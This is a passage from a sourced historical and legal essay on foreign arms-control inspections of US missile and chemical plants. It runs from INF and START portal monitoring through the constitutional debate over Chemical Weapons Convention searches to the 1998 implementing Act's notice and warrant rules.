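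More is recorded about Hughes Technical Services, which supplied most of the American monitors at Votkinsk. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division awarded Hughes the contract in June 1988, and Trembley lists the duties, which included purchasing, equipment maintenance and food service. But Hughes was selling a service, so its contract does not show how the government secured access to any company's factory.

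In San Diego, the government may not have needed the company's permission. The treaty's data list, on the Federation of American Scientists website, identifies the site as Air Force Plant 19, which suggests that the government owned the factory and a private firm operated it. The Los Angeles Times, however, described it as the company's complex. If the Air Force owned the site, General Dynamics could have refused little besides its help.

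### Why the companies cooperated

Roos's remarks are the best direct evidence of why a contractor cooperated, and he gave fear of a diplomatic incident as the motive. Hercules left no comparable statement. Any other explanation has to be inferred from the companies' circumstances.

Both companies depended on the government for missile work. The treaty ended a ground-launched cruise missile program that had cost $3.45 billion through 1987, according to the GAO, but General Dynamics was still building missiles for the Navy at Kearny Mesa. The company would have been foolish to embarrass the Defense Department over a few days of inspections. The department probably did not need to make any threat, and there is no evidence that it did.

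Defense plants also had guards, visitor rules and employees with security clearances before any Soviets arrived, so an escorted visit was a smaller change for them than it would have been for a civilian manufacturer. This is also an inference, and Roos evidently thought his staff needed extra training.

Reimbursement removed one of companies' reasons to object to inspections. But it is unclear whether the payments covered lost production, and they could not make information secret again once inspectors had learned it.

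The narrow scope of the inspections probably mattered more. When Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate, he wrote that the short-notice inspections were designed to protect forces and sensitive facilities outside the treaty (reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*). Inspectors could look only at objects of certain sizes at Plant 19 and had no right to make short-notice visits to Kearny Mesa. General Dynamics never had to decide whether to welcome a Soviet team onto the line where it was building a current missile, so its courtesy at Plant 19 is weak evidence of how it would have treated such a request.

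Even with this narrow scope, the State and Defense departments disagreed over whether the Soviets could inspect all three buildings at one site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State, Defense Depts. Differ on Soviet Plant Inspections*. Senator Pete Wilson of California urged the president to settle the question quickly, citing the importance of the MX, a long-range missile that the United States planned to carry on trains. A company in that position could have prepared one building for inspectors and then learned that they had a right to enter two more.

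In 1991 the GAO listed several issues from the INF Treaty that could matter for later agreements. One was giving contractors a chance to respond to proposals about their property, which suggests that some contractors had learned the terms too late to influence them.

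## Missile contractors under START and New START, 1991 to 2026

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, gave Moscow the right to post monitors at a second rocket plant in Utah, run by the Thiokol Corporation at Promontory. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on July 31, 1991, to reduce their long-range missiles and bombers. By the time it took effect on December 5, 1994, the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken on its obligations and rights under the treaty. The monitors at Magna were watching for a missile that was out of production, but Promontory made the first stage of the Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead missile still in the American arsenal.

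### Why the United States offered Promontory

START limited each side to 1,100 warheads on mobile long-range missiles. The Soviet Union carried its SS-25s on trucks and its SS-24s on trains, and some American analysts doubted that the United States could count them well enough from outside Soviet territory. Monitors at the factory gates could count the missiles as they came out. But the United States had no mobile long-range missiles in service, so it had no matching factory to open in return.

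The government got around this by calling the Peacekeeper a mobile missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The United States had considered making the Peacekeeper mobile but put it in fixed silos. The government also designated a "final assembly area" at the plant that made the first stage. In exchange, it gained the right to monitor Votkinsk and Pavlograd, the Ukrainian factory that assembled the SS-24, according to an official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991).

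Thiokol's plant was open to foreign monitors because of a label the government had put on its missile. It is unclear whether anyone asked the company first.

### What monitoring would have involved

Russia could have set up monitoring at Promontory from January 1995. START's inspection protocol (the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*) required it first to give at least 30 days' notice that it was sending a team to survey the site. That notice would have triggered the host state's most disruptive duties. As at Magna, the United States would have had to fence the plant and send every large vehicle through a single portal. It would also have had to limit the plant to four pedestrian exits, each no more than a meter wide.

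The monitors at Promontory would have seen much more of a current weapon than those at Magna, who could look inside a permitted motor's container only eight times a year. The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the protocol, let START monitors look inside every container that held a Peacekeeper first stage. If they still could not identify the stage, the escort had to take it out for them to examine and measure.

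The rules gave other cargo more protection. If Thiokol had shipped a large crate with a different rocket motor inside, the escort would have had to announce the crate at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal and then satisfy the monitors that it held no Peacekeeper stage. The escort could choose the method, such as opening the crate, removing the contents or letting the monitors take an image through the crate's wall. Thiokol could have asked the escort to open the crate if it feared what an image would reveal. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* states that START did not allow such imaging at all. That is slightly too broad, because the host could choose imaging, although the monitors could not insist on it.

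As at Magna, the inspecting side would have paid for the monitors' housing and meals, but the United States would have paid for their medical care and for two direct telephone lines to the Russian embassy.

### A right that Moscow never used

As of December 1997, Russia had "never exercised" its right to set up a monitoring site at Thiokol's Promontory plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States*. The right ended on April 27, 2001, a year after the United States told Russia that it had stopped producing Peacekeepers. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency later described Promontory as the place where the monitoring site "was to be located", so the Russians evidently never set one up. The Congressional Research Service writes that Russia "withdrew its presence" from the United States when Peacekeeper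 motor production stopped, but this probably refers to the monitors at Magna, who left about five weeks after the Promontory right lapsed.

Moscow's reasons are unclear, though cost was probably one. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and would have had to pay for housing and equipment. It also had less to learn at Promontory than the Americans had at Votkinsk, because a missile in a silo is easier to count from a satellite than one on a truck.

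The United States got almost 15 years of first-hand counts in return for offering a right that Russia never used. American monitors began START work at both Votkinsk and Pavlograd in January 1995. They left Pavlograd that May but stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009, when START was about to expire.

The right was worth less to Russia. It may have deterred some cheating, because anyone planning to build extra Peacekeepers in secret had to allow for monitors arriving at a month's notice. But a month was long enough to move finished stages out of a plant, and monitors could count only the stages that left while they were there.

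Thiokol may have spent little beyond planning, since the protocol did not require a fence until Russia announced that it would send monitors. Monitoring at Promontory never took place, so the case cannot show how a private company copes when foreign monitors examine every unit of a current weapon that it ships.

The protocol also opened plants to suspect-site inspections once monitoring there had ended, as happened at Pavlograd in 1995. It is unclear whether this applied to Promontory, because the rule refers to a "monitored facility" and nobody had ever monitored the plant. However, the one-year deadline that ended Russia's right comes from the same paragraph, so the United States seems to have thought the paragraph covered Thiokol.

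### Suspect-site inspections

A suspect-site inspection was a short-notice search for secret assembly of mobile missiles or their first stages. Despite the name, the inspecting side did not have to suspect anything. It could search only facilities on an agreed list, according to an official analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Washington had once proposed broader challenge inspections, which would have covered any site in either country.

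Two of the three sites on the American list were contractor plants. These were Aerojet's plant in Sacramento, California, and the former Hercules plant at Magna, which Alliant by then owned. The third site was Hill Air Force Base in Utah. From May 1995, Magna was therefore subject to both the INF Treaty and START. The INF monitors at its gates had no right to go inside, but a START team could search the whole site for anything large enough to be, or to hide, a Peacekeeper first stage.

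Inspections ran on a tight timetable. If a Russian team had landed at Travis Air Force Base in California at noon on a Monday, the US government would have known by 8 p.m. on Sunday that it was coming, but not where it would go. The team had to name its site between 4 p.m. on Monday and noon on Tuesday. If it named Aerojet's Sacramento plant at 4 p.m., the plant had one hour to stop large containers and vehicles from leaving. The escorts had to get the team there by 1 a.m., and the search could begin at about 2 a.m., with the same time limit as an INF inspection. Aerojet would still have had longer to prepare for its visitors than the four hours that General Dynamics got in 1988.

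The government also had less control over which inspectors came. Under the protocol, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could reject a proposed resident monitor simply because it found the person unacceptable, but it could reject an inspector only if he was under indictment in the United States or had a criminal conviction or an expulsion on his record. It might therefore have been easier to keep a suspected intelligence officer from monitoring the gates at Promontory than from inspecting Aerojet's buildings. Inspectors also had a diplomat's immunity from lawsuits, which only their own government could waive.

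Russia could search the same site no more than twice a year, and each search counted against the 15 inspections a year that it could otherwise use to check declared missiles and bombers at military sites. This gave Russia a reason not to search the contractor plants, and it is unclear how often, if ever, it did.

The treaty governments could also change how much of a plant was open to inspection. On June 17, 1997, the commission that handled START disputes redrew the boundary of the Sacramento site, according to the State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements* (2002). Inspectors lost access to the parts outside the new boundary, unless those parts fell within another inspection site. Officials from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine initialed the change, and the new site diagram is classified. Aerojet, which had an obvious interest in where the boundary went, was not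 a party to the agreement. The commission could also remove a site from the list. A Department of Defense index of the commission's agreements includes one removing Bershet', a Russian facility.

### Who helped the companies prepare

Like the INF Treaty, START included a plant's own representatives among the escorts, but it contained no guidance on how a company should prepare. In the United States, the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program, which began as a program for contractor plants, provided that guidance. A 2009 Department of Defense instruction, *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)*, replaced a December 2000 directive and assigned responsibilities.

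The Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran the program and sent specially trained teams to advise plants that asked for help. The Defense Security Service, which already dealt with contractors on security, also advised them on inspections and could lend staff to the teams. Contractors that did not ask might still have received educational material, but the instruction did not require them to accept a visit from the advisers.

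The instruction gave responsibility for a plant to the part of the department that administered or funded a contract there. Any part that contacted the plant about inspections had to coordinate with every other part that did so. For example, if a factory made rocket motors for both the Air Force and the Navy, the Air Force had to coordinate with the Navy before having the factory cover equipment for an inspection, since this might affect the Navy's program. But both services were responsible for the plant, and the instruction did not specify which would prevail if they disagreed.

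The Defense Threat Reduction Agency assessed a plant's vulnerabilities by analyzing what inspectors under a particular treaty might learn there. Other agencies helped on request. The Defense Intelligence Agency studied what inspectors could learn from published literature and images, as well as the risk that technology would leak. The National Security Agency advised on information systems and on how a site's routine operations might reveal secrets. Extra rules applied to special access programs, which are classified projects with unusually tight limits on who may know about them.

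All this was meant to protect the government's secrets. Under the instruction, contractor plants could get help if they were "responsible for protecting DoD equities", meaning things in which the Defense Department had a stake. A trade secret in a military product would often qualify, but one from the company's civilian business might not. Companies without defense contracts could also get advice if they asked and officials authorized it, though they might have to pay.

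Only federal officers and employees could serve on the group that coordinated the program, so company employees could not join. The agency also had to make sure its contacts with outsiders did not compromise American positions in treaty talks. This was a sensible precaution, but it could have prevented officials from telling a company about a proposed inspection rule while there was still time to change it. The GAO had raised much the same problem in 1991.

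### New START moved inspections away from the factories

START expired on December 5, 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect on February 5, 2011, and had no portal monitoring. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes the new treaty's checks as less costly and complex than START's.

One reason for the change was that the factories were much less busy. The Soviet Union had built dozens of mobile missiles a year in the 1980s, but by 2010 Russia was adding only six or seven a year to its force. Months could pass without a missile to inspect, and an American inspector at Votkinsk called the work "very monotonous". Critics of the new treaty objected that the United States would lose its independent count of new missiles and have to rely on serial numbers that Russia supplied. American negotiators answered that inspectors could check those numbers at the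 bases. Each side also had to notify the other at least 48 hours before a missile left a production plant, so the treaty still covered manufacturers' shipments, though foreign monitors no longer watched them.

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, compared with 28 under START. Ten were for missile, submarine and bomber bases. The other eight were for places such as storage and repair facilities, test ranges and training sites, and for former sites that a country had taken off the list. The Congressional Research Service names no production plants among the places open to inspection, and New START did not include the suspect-site inspections that had covered Aerojet and Alliant. The quota is therefore not evidence that Russian teams regularly visited American missile companies.

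Russia's early inspections fit this reading. In the first 11 months, its teams made 17 inspections in the United States, at bases, test ranges, and sites where the military stored, converted or eliminated weapons. Some contractors may still have met inspectors, because a site's category depended on what it did, not on who ran it. A company that repaired missiles at a listed facility could have had Russian inspectors in its workshop. But the government would have declared that site for its role in the nuclear force, which is different from a company opening its own production line.

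New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving Russia and the United States with no treaty right to inspect each other's missile sites. The expiration probably made little difference to the contractors, whose plants had not been part of the inspection system since START expired in 2009.

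## The constitutional dispute over inspecting private property, 1988 to 1998

The missile companies depended on government business, and there is no sign that any of them went to court to keep Soviet or Russian inspectors out. The Chemical Weapons Convention would affect far more companies, many of them civilian manufacturers. The law professor John Yoo reports in *The new sovereignty and the old constitution* (1998) that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 10,000 American sites might qualify for inspection. A challenge inspection could take place anywhere in the country, even where nobody worked with chemicals. The treaty reached so widely because chemical weapons are easy to hide. Yoo writes that a 1,600-square-foot laboratory can make 100 tons of them in a year.

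Governments signed the treaty in January 1993, and the Senate approved it in April 1997. By then, American lawyers had been arguing for almost a decade about whether the United States could carry out such a treaty without violating its own Constitution. Soon after the INF Treaty was signed, Koplow (1988) argued in *Arms Control Inspection* that many inspection procedures would be constitutional, some would require a warrant, and others would be unconstitutional even with one. He advised the government to resolve these questions before negotiating and to let the Fourth Amendment shape its proposals.

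The case for a conflict had three premises.

1. A treaty cannot authorize what the Constitution forbids.
2. An inspection that the US government arranges is a government search, even if foreigners carry it out.
3. A government search of business premises normally requires the owner's consent or a warrant.

If all three are true, the United States cannot guarantee that inspectors will get into a private plant. The owner may refuse, and a judge may then refuse to issue a warrant.

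### Treaties and the Constitution

Hardly anyone disputed the first premise, that no treaty can authorize the government to do what the Constitution prohibits. The Supreme Court had held this in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) and related cases, which concerned agreements that let American courts-martial try civilians accompanying the armed forces abroad. The Court ruled that these trials violated the right to a jury.

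Courts were nevertheless reluctant to interfere with treaties. Yoo quotes a scholar who observed that the Supreme Court had never held a treaty provision unconstitutional. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, replied that the Court had also never declined to decide a case on foreign policy grounds when individual liberties were at stake. A chemical company with a Fourth Amendment claim could therefore expect a court to hear it, but perhaps not to be sympathetic.

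### Whose search is it?

Burrus Carnahan's *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991) was the main dissent from the second premise. Carnahan argued that the Fourth Amendment limits the US government, not foreign governments or international organizations. American courts had accepted evidence from searches by foreign police, even when American agents had supplied the tip or attended the search. In one case, a US deputy sheriff had interpreted for Mexican police. The amendment applied only if the Americans had turned the search into a joint venture or used the foreign police as their agents.

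Carnahan thought an arms control inspection differed even more from an American search, because the host state hopes the inspectors will find nothing. On this view, the escorts could give the inspectors the help the treaty required but should not suggest more rooms to inspect.

*Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, took the opposite position. Stockton wrote it with Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman, of Argonne National Laboratory. They pointed out that Congress would have to pass a law to let the inspectors in, and that the government would have to compel any owner who refused. They knew of no American decision suggesting that the Constitution did not apply when foreign officials searched Americans inside the United States.

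This is the better argument. Mexican police who search a house in Mexico rely on Mexican law, but an international inspector at a plant in Ohio would have only the authority that American law gave him. Despite his own theory, Carnahan recommended that Congress provide for warrants, which would remove any remaining doubt.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects places where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that federal environmental officials did not conduct a search when they observed Dow's chemical plants from an aircraft. But it added that Dow had a legitimate expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings, which arms inspectors would want to enter.

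The modern rules on inspections date from 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco housing inspector wanted to see a ground-floor unit whose tenant was apparently living there in breach of the building's permit. The tenant refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. The Supreme Court sided with the tenant but made inspection warrants easier to get. Officials did not need evidence that a particular apartment broke the rules, as long as they met reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect. In *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the warrant requirement to businesses, though it said they could expect less privacy than a home.

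*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) tested these rules on a national program. The business owner, Barlow, turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Labor Department got a court order requiring him to admit the inspector, but he still refused and sued, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011). The Supreme Court ruled for him. It explained that the department could have obtained an administrative warrant by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry in an area.

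Routine chemical inspections fit this model well. Suppose the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, picked a pesticide plant in Louisiana from those the United States had declared. If the owner refused entry, the government could show a judge how the OPCW had chosen the plant, without accusing anyone of making weapons. Carnahan called a decision by the OPCW "the ultimate neutral source", because the people making it were outside the American executive branch.

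### Inspections without a warrant

Some supporters of the treaty wanted to avoid warrants, because a judge who refused one could put the United States in breach. Carnahan cites a 1988 article by Tanzman for the idea of a foreign affairs exception to the Fourth Amendment. The idea drew on rulings that let the government wiretap without a warrant for intelligence purposes. Carnahan thought *Reid v. Covert* should have put an end to it.

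A more promising approach used the rule for closely regulated industries. The Supreme Court had allowed inspections without a warrant in trades such as liquor and mining, where owners know that officials will visit. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it explained that the statute authorizing such inspections must substitute for a warrant. The statute must notify owners that the searches are lawful and limited in scope, and it must limit inspectors' discretion.

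Stockton and his co-authors thought that Congress could write a law of this kind for plants that handled chemicals on the treaty's first two lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and the chemicals most closely related to them. Schedule 2 covers other dangerous chemicals that have some commercial uses. But the 1991 draft of the treaty did not set how often inspectors would come, and the Supreme Court had objected to searches so rare or unpredictable that an owner had no real reason to expect them.

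The final treaty only partly solved this problem. It limited most declared plants to two routine inspections a year, but a plant could still go for years without any. The exception also could not cover every business. In *Barlow's*, the Court had struck down a law that let safety inspectors enter nearly any business without a warrant, and Carnahan concluded that the same reasoning would rule out warrantless challenge inspections.

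Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that the whole exception was "pernicious to the core". In his view, the Fourth Amendment requires a disinterested person to decide whether particular facts justify a particular search. Under the exception, an agency could escape this requirement by regulating an industry heavily enough. Tanzman himself had called it ironic that the law treated very intrusive inspection rules as a form of privacy protection. Pilon's criticism has force, but he was criticizing Supreme Court doctrine, which lower courts had to apply. His criticism also mattered less once the government decided to seek warrants.

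### Consent given in advance by contract

A company that had agreed to inspections in a government contract might have given up its right to insist on a warrant.

The leading case was *Zap v. United States* (1946). To win government contracts, Zap had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts and records. The Supreme Court held that he had "voluntarily waived" any claim to privacy in documents about those contracts. The Court vacated the judgment on other grounds the following year, which makes the case weaker authority, but lower courts continued to reason in the same way. One held that a bank with federal contracts had consented to reasonable searches to check its compliance with them. Others upheld inspections of pharmacists' records under contracts to supply drugs to welfare and Medicaid patients.

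Stockton and his co-authors recommended that the government demand such consent from contractors and licensees whose work involved national security, but thought it would be "a significant leap" to demand it from every contractor. The condition had to be rationally connected to the bargain, and two cases show how courts applied that requirement.

- In *United States v. Geophysical Corp. of Alaska*, a company needed a federal permit to explore for oil and gas offshore. The permit required it to hand over its data, which the government could later publish. The court upheld the condition, because collecting such data was part of the purpose of the permit program.
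- In *Parks v. Watson*, a city offered to sell land to a developer if he gave it his geothermal wells for free. The court rejected the condition, because the wells had nothing to do with the city's reasons for selling the land.

Under this test, the Navy could probably require a company that makes its rocket motors to admit treaty inspectors to the motor factory. It would have more trouble requiring the company to admit them to a paint factory that was in another state and did no government work.

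The paper also reports finding no case about a federal licensing program designed to extract Fourth Amendment waivers from a broad class of businesses. In the cases it does cite, the contractors had agreed only to inspections or audits by American authorities. A court might well apply the same reasoning to foreign inspectors, especially if the contract mentioned them explicitly, but it would be going beyond those cases.

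Government-owned plants raised fewer problems. The federal government has no Fourth Amendment rights against itself, so it can let inspectors into any plant that it owns and operates. Its power to do so was less clear at a plant like Air Force Plant 19, where General Dynamics might have had its own expectation of privacy in its offices and files.

### The Justice Department's answer

On September 10, 1996, Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that the treaty and the bill to carry it out were consistent with the Fourth Amendment. His testimony, the Department of Justice's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), relied on consent and warrants, with an exception for emergencies.

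Shiffrin expected most companies to consent, since the chemical industry's trade groups supported the treaty. If the owner of a declared plant refused, the government would seek an administrative warrant. Its affidavit would have to state that the treaty was in force, that the plant was subject to the kind of inspection requested, that officials had followed the required procedures, and that the search would stay within the treaty's limits. The warrant would name the areas and documents open to inspection. Shiffrin argued that chemical companies were already heavily regulated and would know from their declarations that inspectors might come.

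Inspections of undeclared sites were harder to justify under the Constitution. If another country accused a furniture warehouse of hiding nerve gas, for example, the warehouse would probably not belong to a closely regulated industry. The government might need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

Hersey and Ventura argued that challenge inspections would meet the standard for neither a criminal nor an administrative warrant. For a criminal warrant, a judge asks how reliable an informant is and how he learned what he claims to know, but the accusing government would not have to reveal its sources or specify which rooms to search. An administrative warrant requires a site to be chosen under a general plan, whereas a challenge inspection singles out one site on suspicion. Inspectors could also ask for chemical samples, company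 records and computer files, far more than the housing inspector wanted from Camara.

They overstated the first point. The treaty, which they quote, requires the accusing state to supply "all appropriate information on the basis of which the concern has arisen". A government with satellite pictures and a defector's testimony could give an American judge a good deal of evidence. But it might withhold that evidence to protect its sources, leaving the judge with little more than an accusation.

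Their objection to administrative warrants is stronger. Carnahan would have treated a foreign government's request as neutral because it did not come from the American executive branch. But a rival government may choose a company for its own reasons, such as an interest in the company's technology. Stockton and his co-authors, who generally wanted inspections to go ahead, also thought that the Fourth Amendment gave the strongest protection against searches based on suspicion. Congress came closer to the critics' position in 1998, when it chose the criminal standard for challenge inspections that a company refuses.

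### Stopping a search or paying for it later

Even with a valid warrant, inspectors might have missed the treaty's deadline if a company challenged the inspection in court. The treaty required challenge inspectors to get inside a site within 108 hours of arriving at the point of entry, and a lawsuit could easily take longer. The bill introduced in April 1997 therefore barred courts from issuing injunctions against inspections. It also allowed fines of up to $50,000 for a refusal and counted each further day as a new violation.

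Hersey and Ventura considered the ban on injunctions unconstitutional, because only an injunction could prevent an illegal search. Tanzman had proposed a similar ban in 1994 and suggested that companies seek damages afterward. He noted that Congress had blocked injunctions before when the public interest required it. Pilon answered that the cases Tanzman cited involved income tax, and asked whether Tanzman would also let the government restrict people's speech as long as it paid them.

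A company that lost a trade secret through an inspection would have had trouble collecting damages. A trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government must pay if it takes one for public use. But Carnahan warned that the United States could blame the loss on the inspector or the international organization. It would also be hard to prove that the inspection was the source if the company's secret process turned up in a foreign factory months later.

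He suggested a simpler claims procedure, perhaps modeled on NATO's. Under that procedure, when one ally's forces cause damage in another's territory, the host country pays its own citizens and recovers 75 percent from the country that sent the troops. Because the host bears a quarter of the cost, it has a reason to reject inflated claims. A similar arrangement for inspections would have let an American company bring its claim to its own government instead of suing an organization based abroad.

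### Foreign inspectors and federal power

Yoo's main objection was based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause and would have applied even if every search were reasonable. He set it out in Senate testimony that became the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). The clause gives the president, the Senate, the courts and the heads of departments the power to choose federal officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer and must be appointed this way.

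Yoo argued that the treaty's inspectors would exercise the authority of federal officers. They would decide which American sites to search, enter them, read documents and question employees. Without a federal law authorizing them, they would have no more right to enter a plant than any member of the public. American voters and the president could not remove them if they abused their power. By comparison, the courts and the attorney general had treated tax inspectors and army chaplains as officers.

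The Justice Department replied that the clause covers people who hold positions in the federal government, which international inspectors do not. Yoo thought this would create an obvious loophole, because Congress could avoid the clause by giving federal powers to outsiders. His point is serious, but the cases he cited concerned people who already worked within the American government. The Supreme Court had not decided whether the same rule applied to an international inspector whose visit depended on a treaty. Yoo acknowledged that ambiguities in the Court's approach might allow the treaty to be reconciled with the Constitution.

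One remedy he offered was for American officials to handle the equipment, take the samples and question the staff while the international team watched and advised, much as escorts had taken the photographs during INF inspections. Another was to appoint the inspectors as officers of the United States. The Constitution does not require officers to be citizens, although Congress would have to consent if an inspector also held a post in a foreign government.

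Neither remedy dealt with the OPCW's power to choose the sites. Yoo wanted to check that power by requiring approval for each search from a federal judge who had a real right to refuse. The Justice Department's plan for warrants met much of this demand, but he complained that the 1996 bill made warrants optional. His own plan left open what would happen to companies that consented, because no judge would review the OPCW's choice of their sites.

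Pilon, who largely agreed with Yoo, doubted that any of this could save the treaty. He argued that the more the United States did to make the treaty constitutional, the less useful it would be for catching cheats.

### The treaty's constitutional exception

The negotiators had anticipated part of this problem. Paragraph 41 of the treaty's rules on challenge inspections requires a host state to give inspectors the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property rights or searches and seizures. The state may not use this provision to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way.

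Suppose another country accused the furniture warehouse of storing nerve gas, the owner refused to admit inspectors, and a judge found too little evidence for a warrant. The Department of Justice emphasized that the United States could keep the inspectors out without breaking the treaty. The United States would still have to try to settle the matter, perhaps by supplying shipping records or asking the owner to allow a limited visit.

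Hersey and Ventura thought that relying on the proviso would be politically disastrous. The accusing country would still not know what was in the warehouse, and it would probably assume the worst. Other governments could also use the same excuse. If Iran refused an inspection to protect a factory owner's rights, they argued, Americans would reasonably suspect a cover-up, so the United States could not expect other countries to accept the same explanation.

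The proviso still has some value, because an owner with nothing to hide may consent, and an accusation backed by good evidence may be enough for a warrant. It does the most harm when a suspicion is correct but the evidence is thin, because other countries would then learn the most from an inspection and an American judge would be least able to authorize it.

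## Chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1998 to 2026

On October 21, 1998, Congress responded to the constitutional dispute over chemical inspections by passing the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. The Act opened private plants to OPCW inspectors, including plants that had never held a government contract. In June 1999, President Clinton divided the work in an order reproduced on govinfo. The State Department became the United States National Authority, which deals with the OPCW. The Commerce Department wrote the rules for companies and became responsible for obtaining warrants. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now hosts and escorts the inspectors.

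### Which plants have to declare

The treaty's schedules sort chemicals by how toxic they are, whether armies have used them and how much industry uses them. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals not on any schedule. The Bureau of Export Administration explained in *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), a proposed version of the American rules, that the aim was to identify plants capable of making warfare agents or their ingredients.

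Companies must declare their activities each year once they pass certain thresholds, such as 100 grams for Schedule 1 chemicals or 30 metric tons for a Schedule 3 chemical. The threshold for inspection is often higher. BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* lists the current limits.

| Type of plant | Open to inspection above | Notice of a routine visit | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
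| Schedule 1 | 100 grams a year | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | Set for each plant |
| Schedule 2 | 10 metric tons a year of most listed chemicals, less for a few | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 metric tons a year | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons a year | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours |

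For Schedule 2, a plant counts the chemicals it processes or consumes as well as those it produces. An ink factory that buys 5 metric tons a year of a typical Schedule 2 chemical has to declare it, even though it makes no chemicals for sale. But the factory will not get routine visits, because 5 tons is below the inspection threshold, which is ten times the declaration threshold.

### Why the industry supported the treaty

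Trade probably gave chemical companies a strong reason to support the treaty. After April 28, 2000, the treaty barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. If the United States had stayed out, an American producer of these chemicals would have lost its customers in every member country, while a German competitor could have kept selling to them. Missile companies had cooperated with inspectors partly because the US government was their main customer, but a chemical company might want its country in the treaty even if it sold nothing to the government.

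Companies also had an interest in showing that they were not supplying chemical weapons programs, though it is hard to tell how much this influenced them. The legal protections in the 1998 Act made inspections easier to accept, but they cannot explain the industry's original support, which came before the Act. Drug companies were much less willing to accept a similar plan for biological weapons.

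### Inspectors from an international organization

OPCW inspectors work for an organization with 193 member states, whereas the inspectors at Magna and San Diego worked for the Soviet government, which owned factories that competed with the ones they visited. The treaty also restricts what OPCW inspectors may disclose. The OPCW selects lower-risk plants at random, giving some weight to geography and to what it knows about each site. This makes it difficult for a rival government to send inspectors to a particular company. American officials also have less reason to worry about retaliation against their own inspectors than they did when Soviet complaints from Magna could affect Americans at Votkinsk.

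The risk of espionage remains, because each inspector is a citizen of some country and may be loyal to its government. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections* subchapter, the President may consider whether an inspector would endanger U.S. security or "economic well-being" when deciding whether to object to that person, and no court can review the decision.

A company that trusts the inspectors also has to trust the OPCW's computer security, because someone could steal the company's information from the organization. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the organization blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between October 2025 and March 2026, including an advanced attack of a kind that could have exposed confidential information.

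### Notice, consent and warrants

The State Department must send written notice to a plant's owner and operator within six hours of the OPCW announcing a routine inspection, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the time of the visit, the reason the OPCW chose the plant and the inspectors' names. BIS also asks for the company's consent, and seeks an administrative warrant if the company does not agree within four hours of receiving the notice.

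The company has little chance of stopping the warrant. A judge must "promptly issue" it if the government's affidavit covers the points in the Act, which are similar to those the Justice Department described in 1996. The judge hears only from the government (*ex parte*) unless the government requests otherwise.

A refusal would probably not delay the inspectors much either. If the State Department took its full six hours and the company its full four, BIS would still have 110 hours to get a warrant before the inspectors arrived at a Schedule 3 plant, and 38 hours for a Schedule 2 plant. For a Schedule 1 plant, it would have 14 hours before the team reached the country.

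Challenge inspections are faster and harder to authorize. The OPCW must give the United States only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal warrant under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

The government must also send the owner "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accusing country supplied. This is fair to an innocent company, but it could discourage a country from making an accusation that relies on an informant inside the plant. The word "appropriate" presumably gives officials some room to hold back details.

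### The right to refuse and the ban on refusing

Two neighboring sections of the Act seem to contradict each other. One lets an owner withhold consent for any reason, but the next section in the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to willfully keep inspectors out, or to delay or obstruct their work, when the Act authorizes the inspection.

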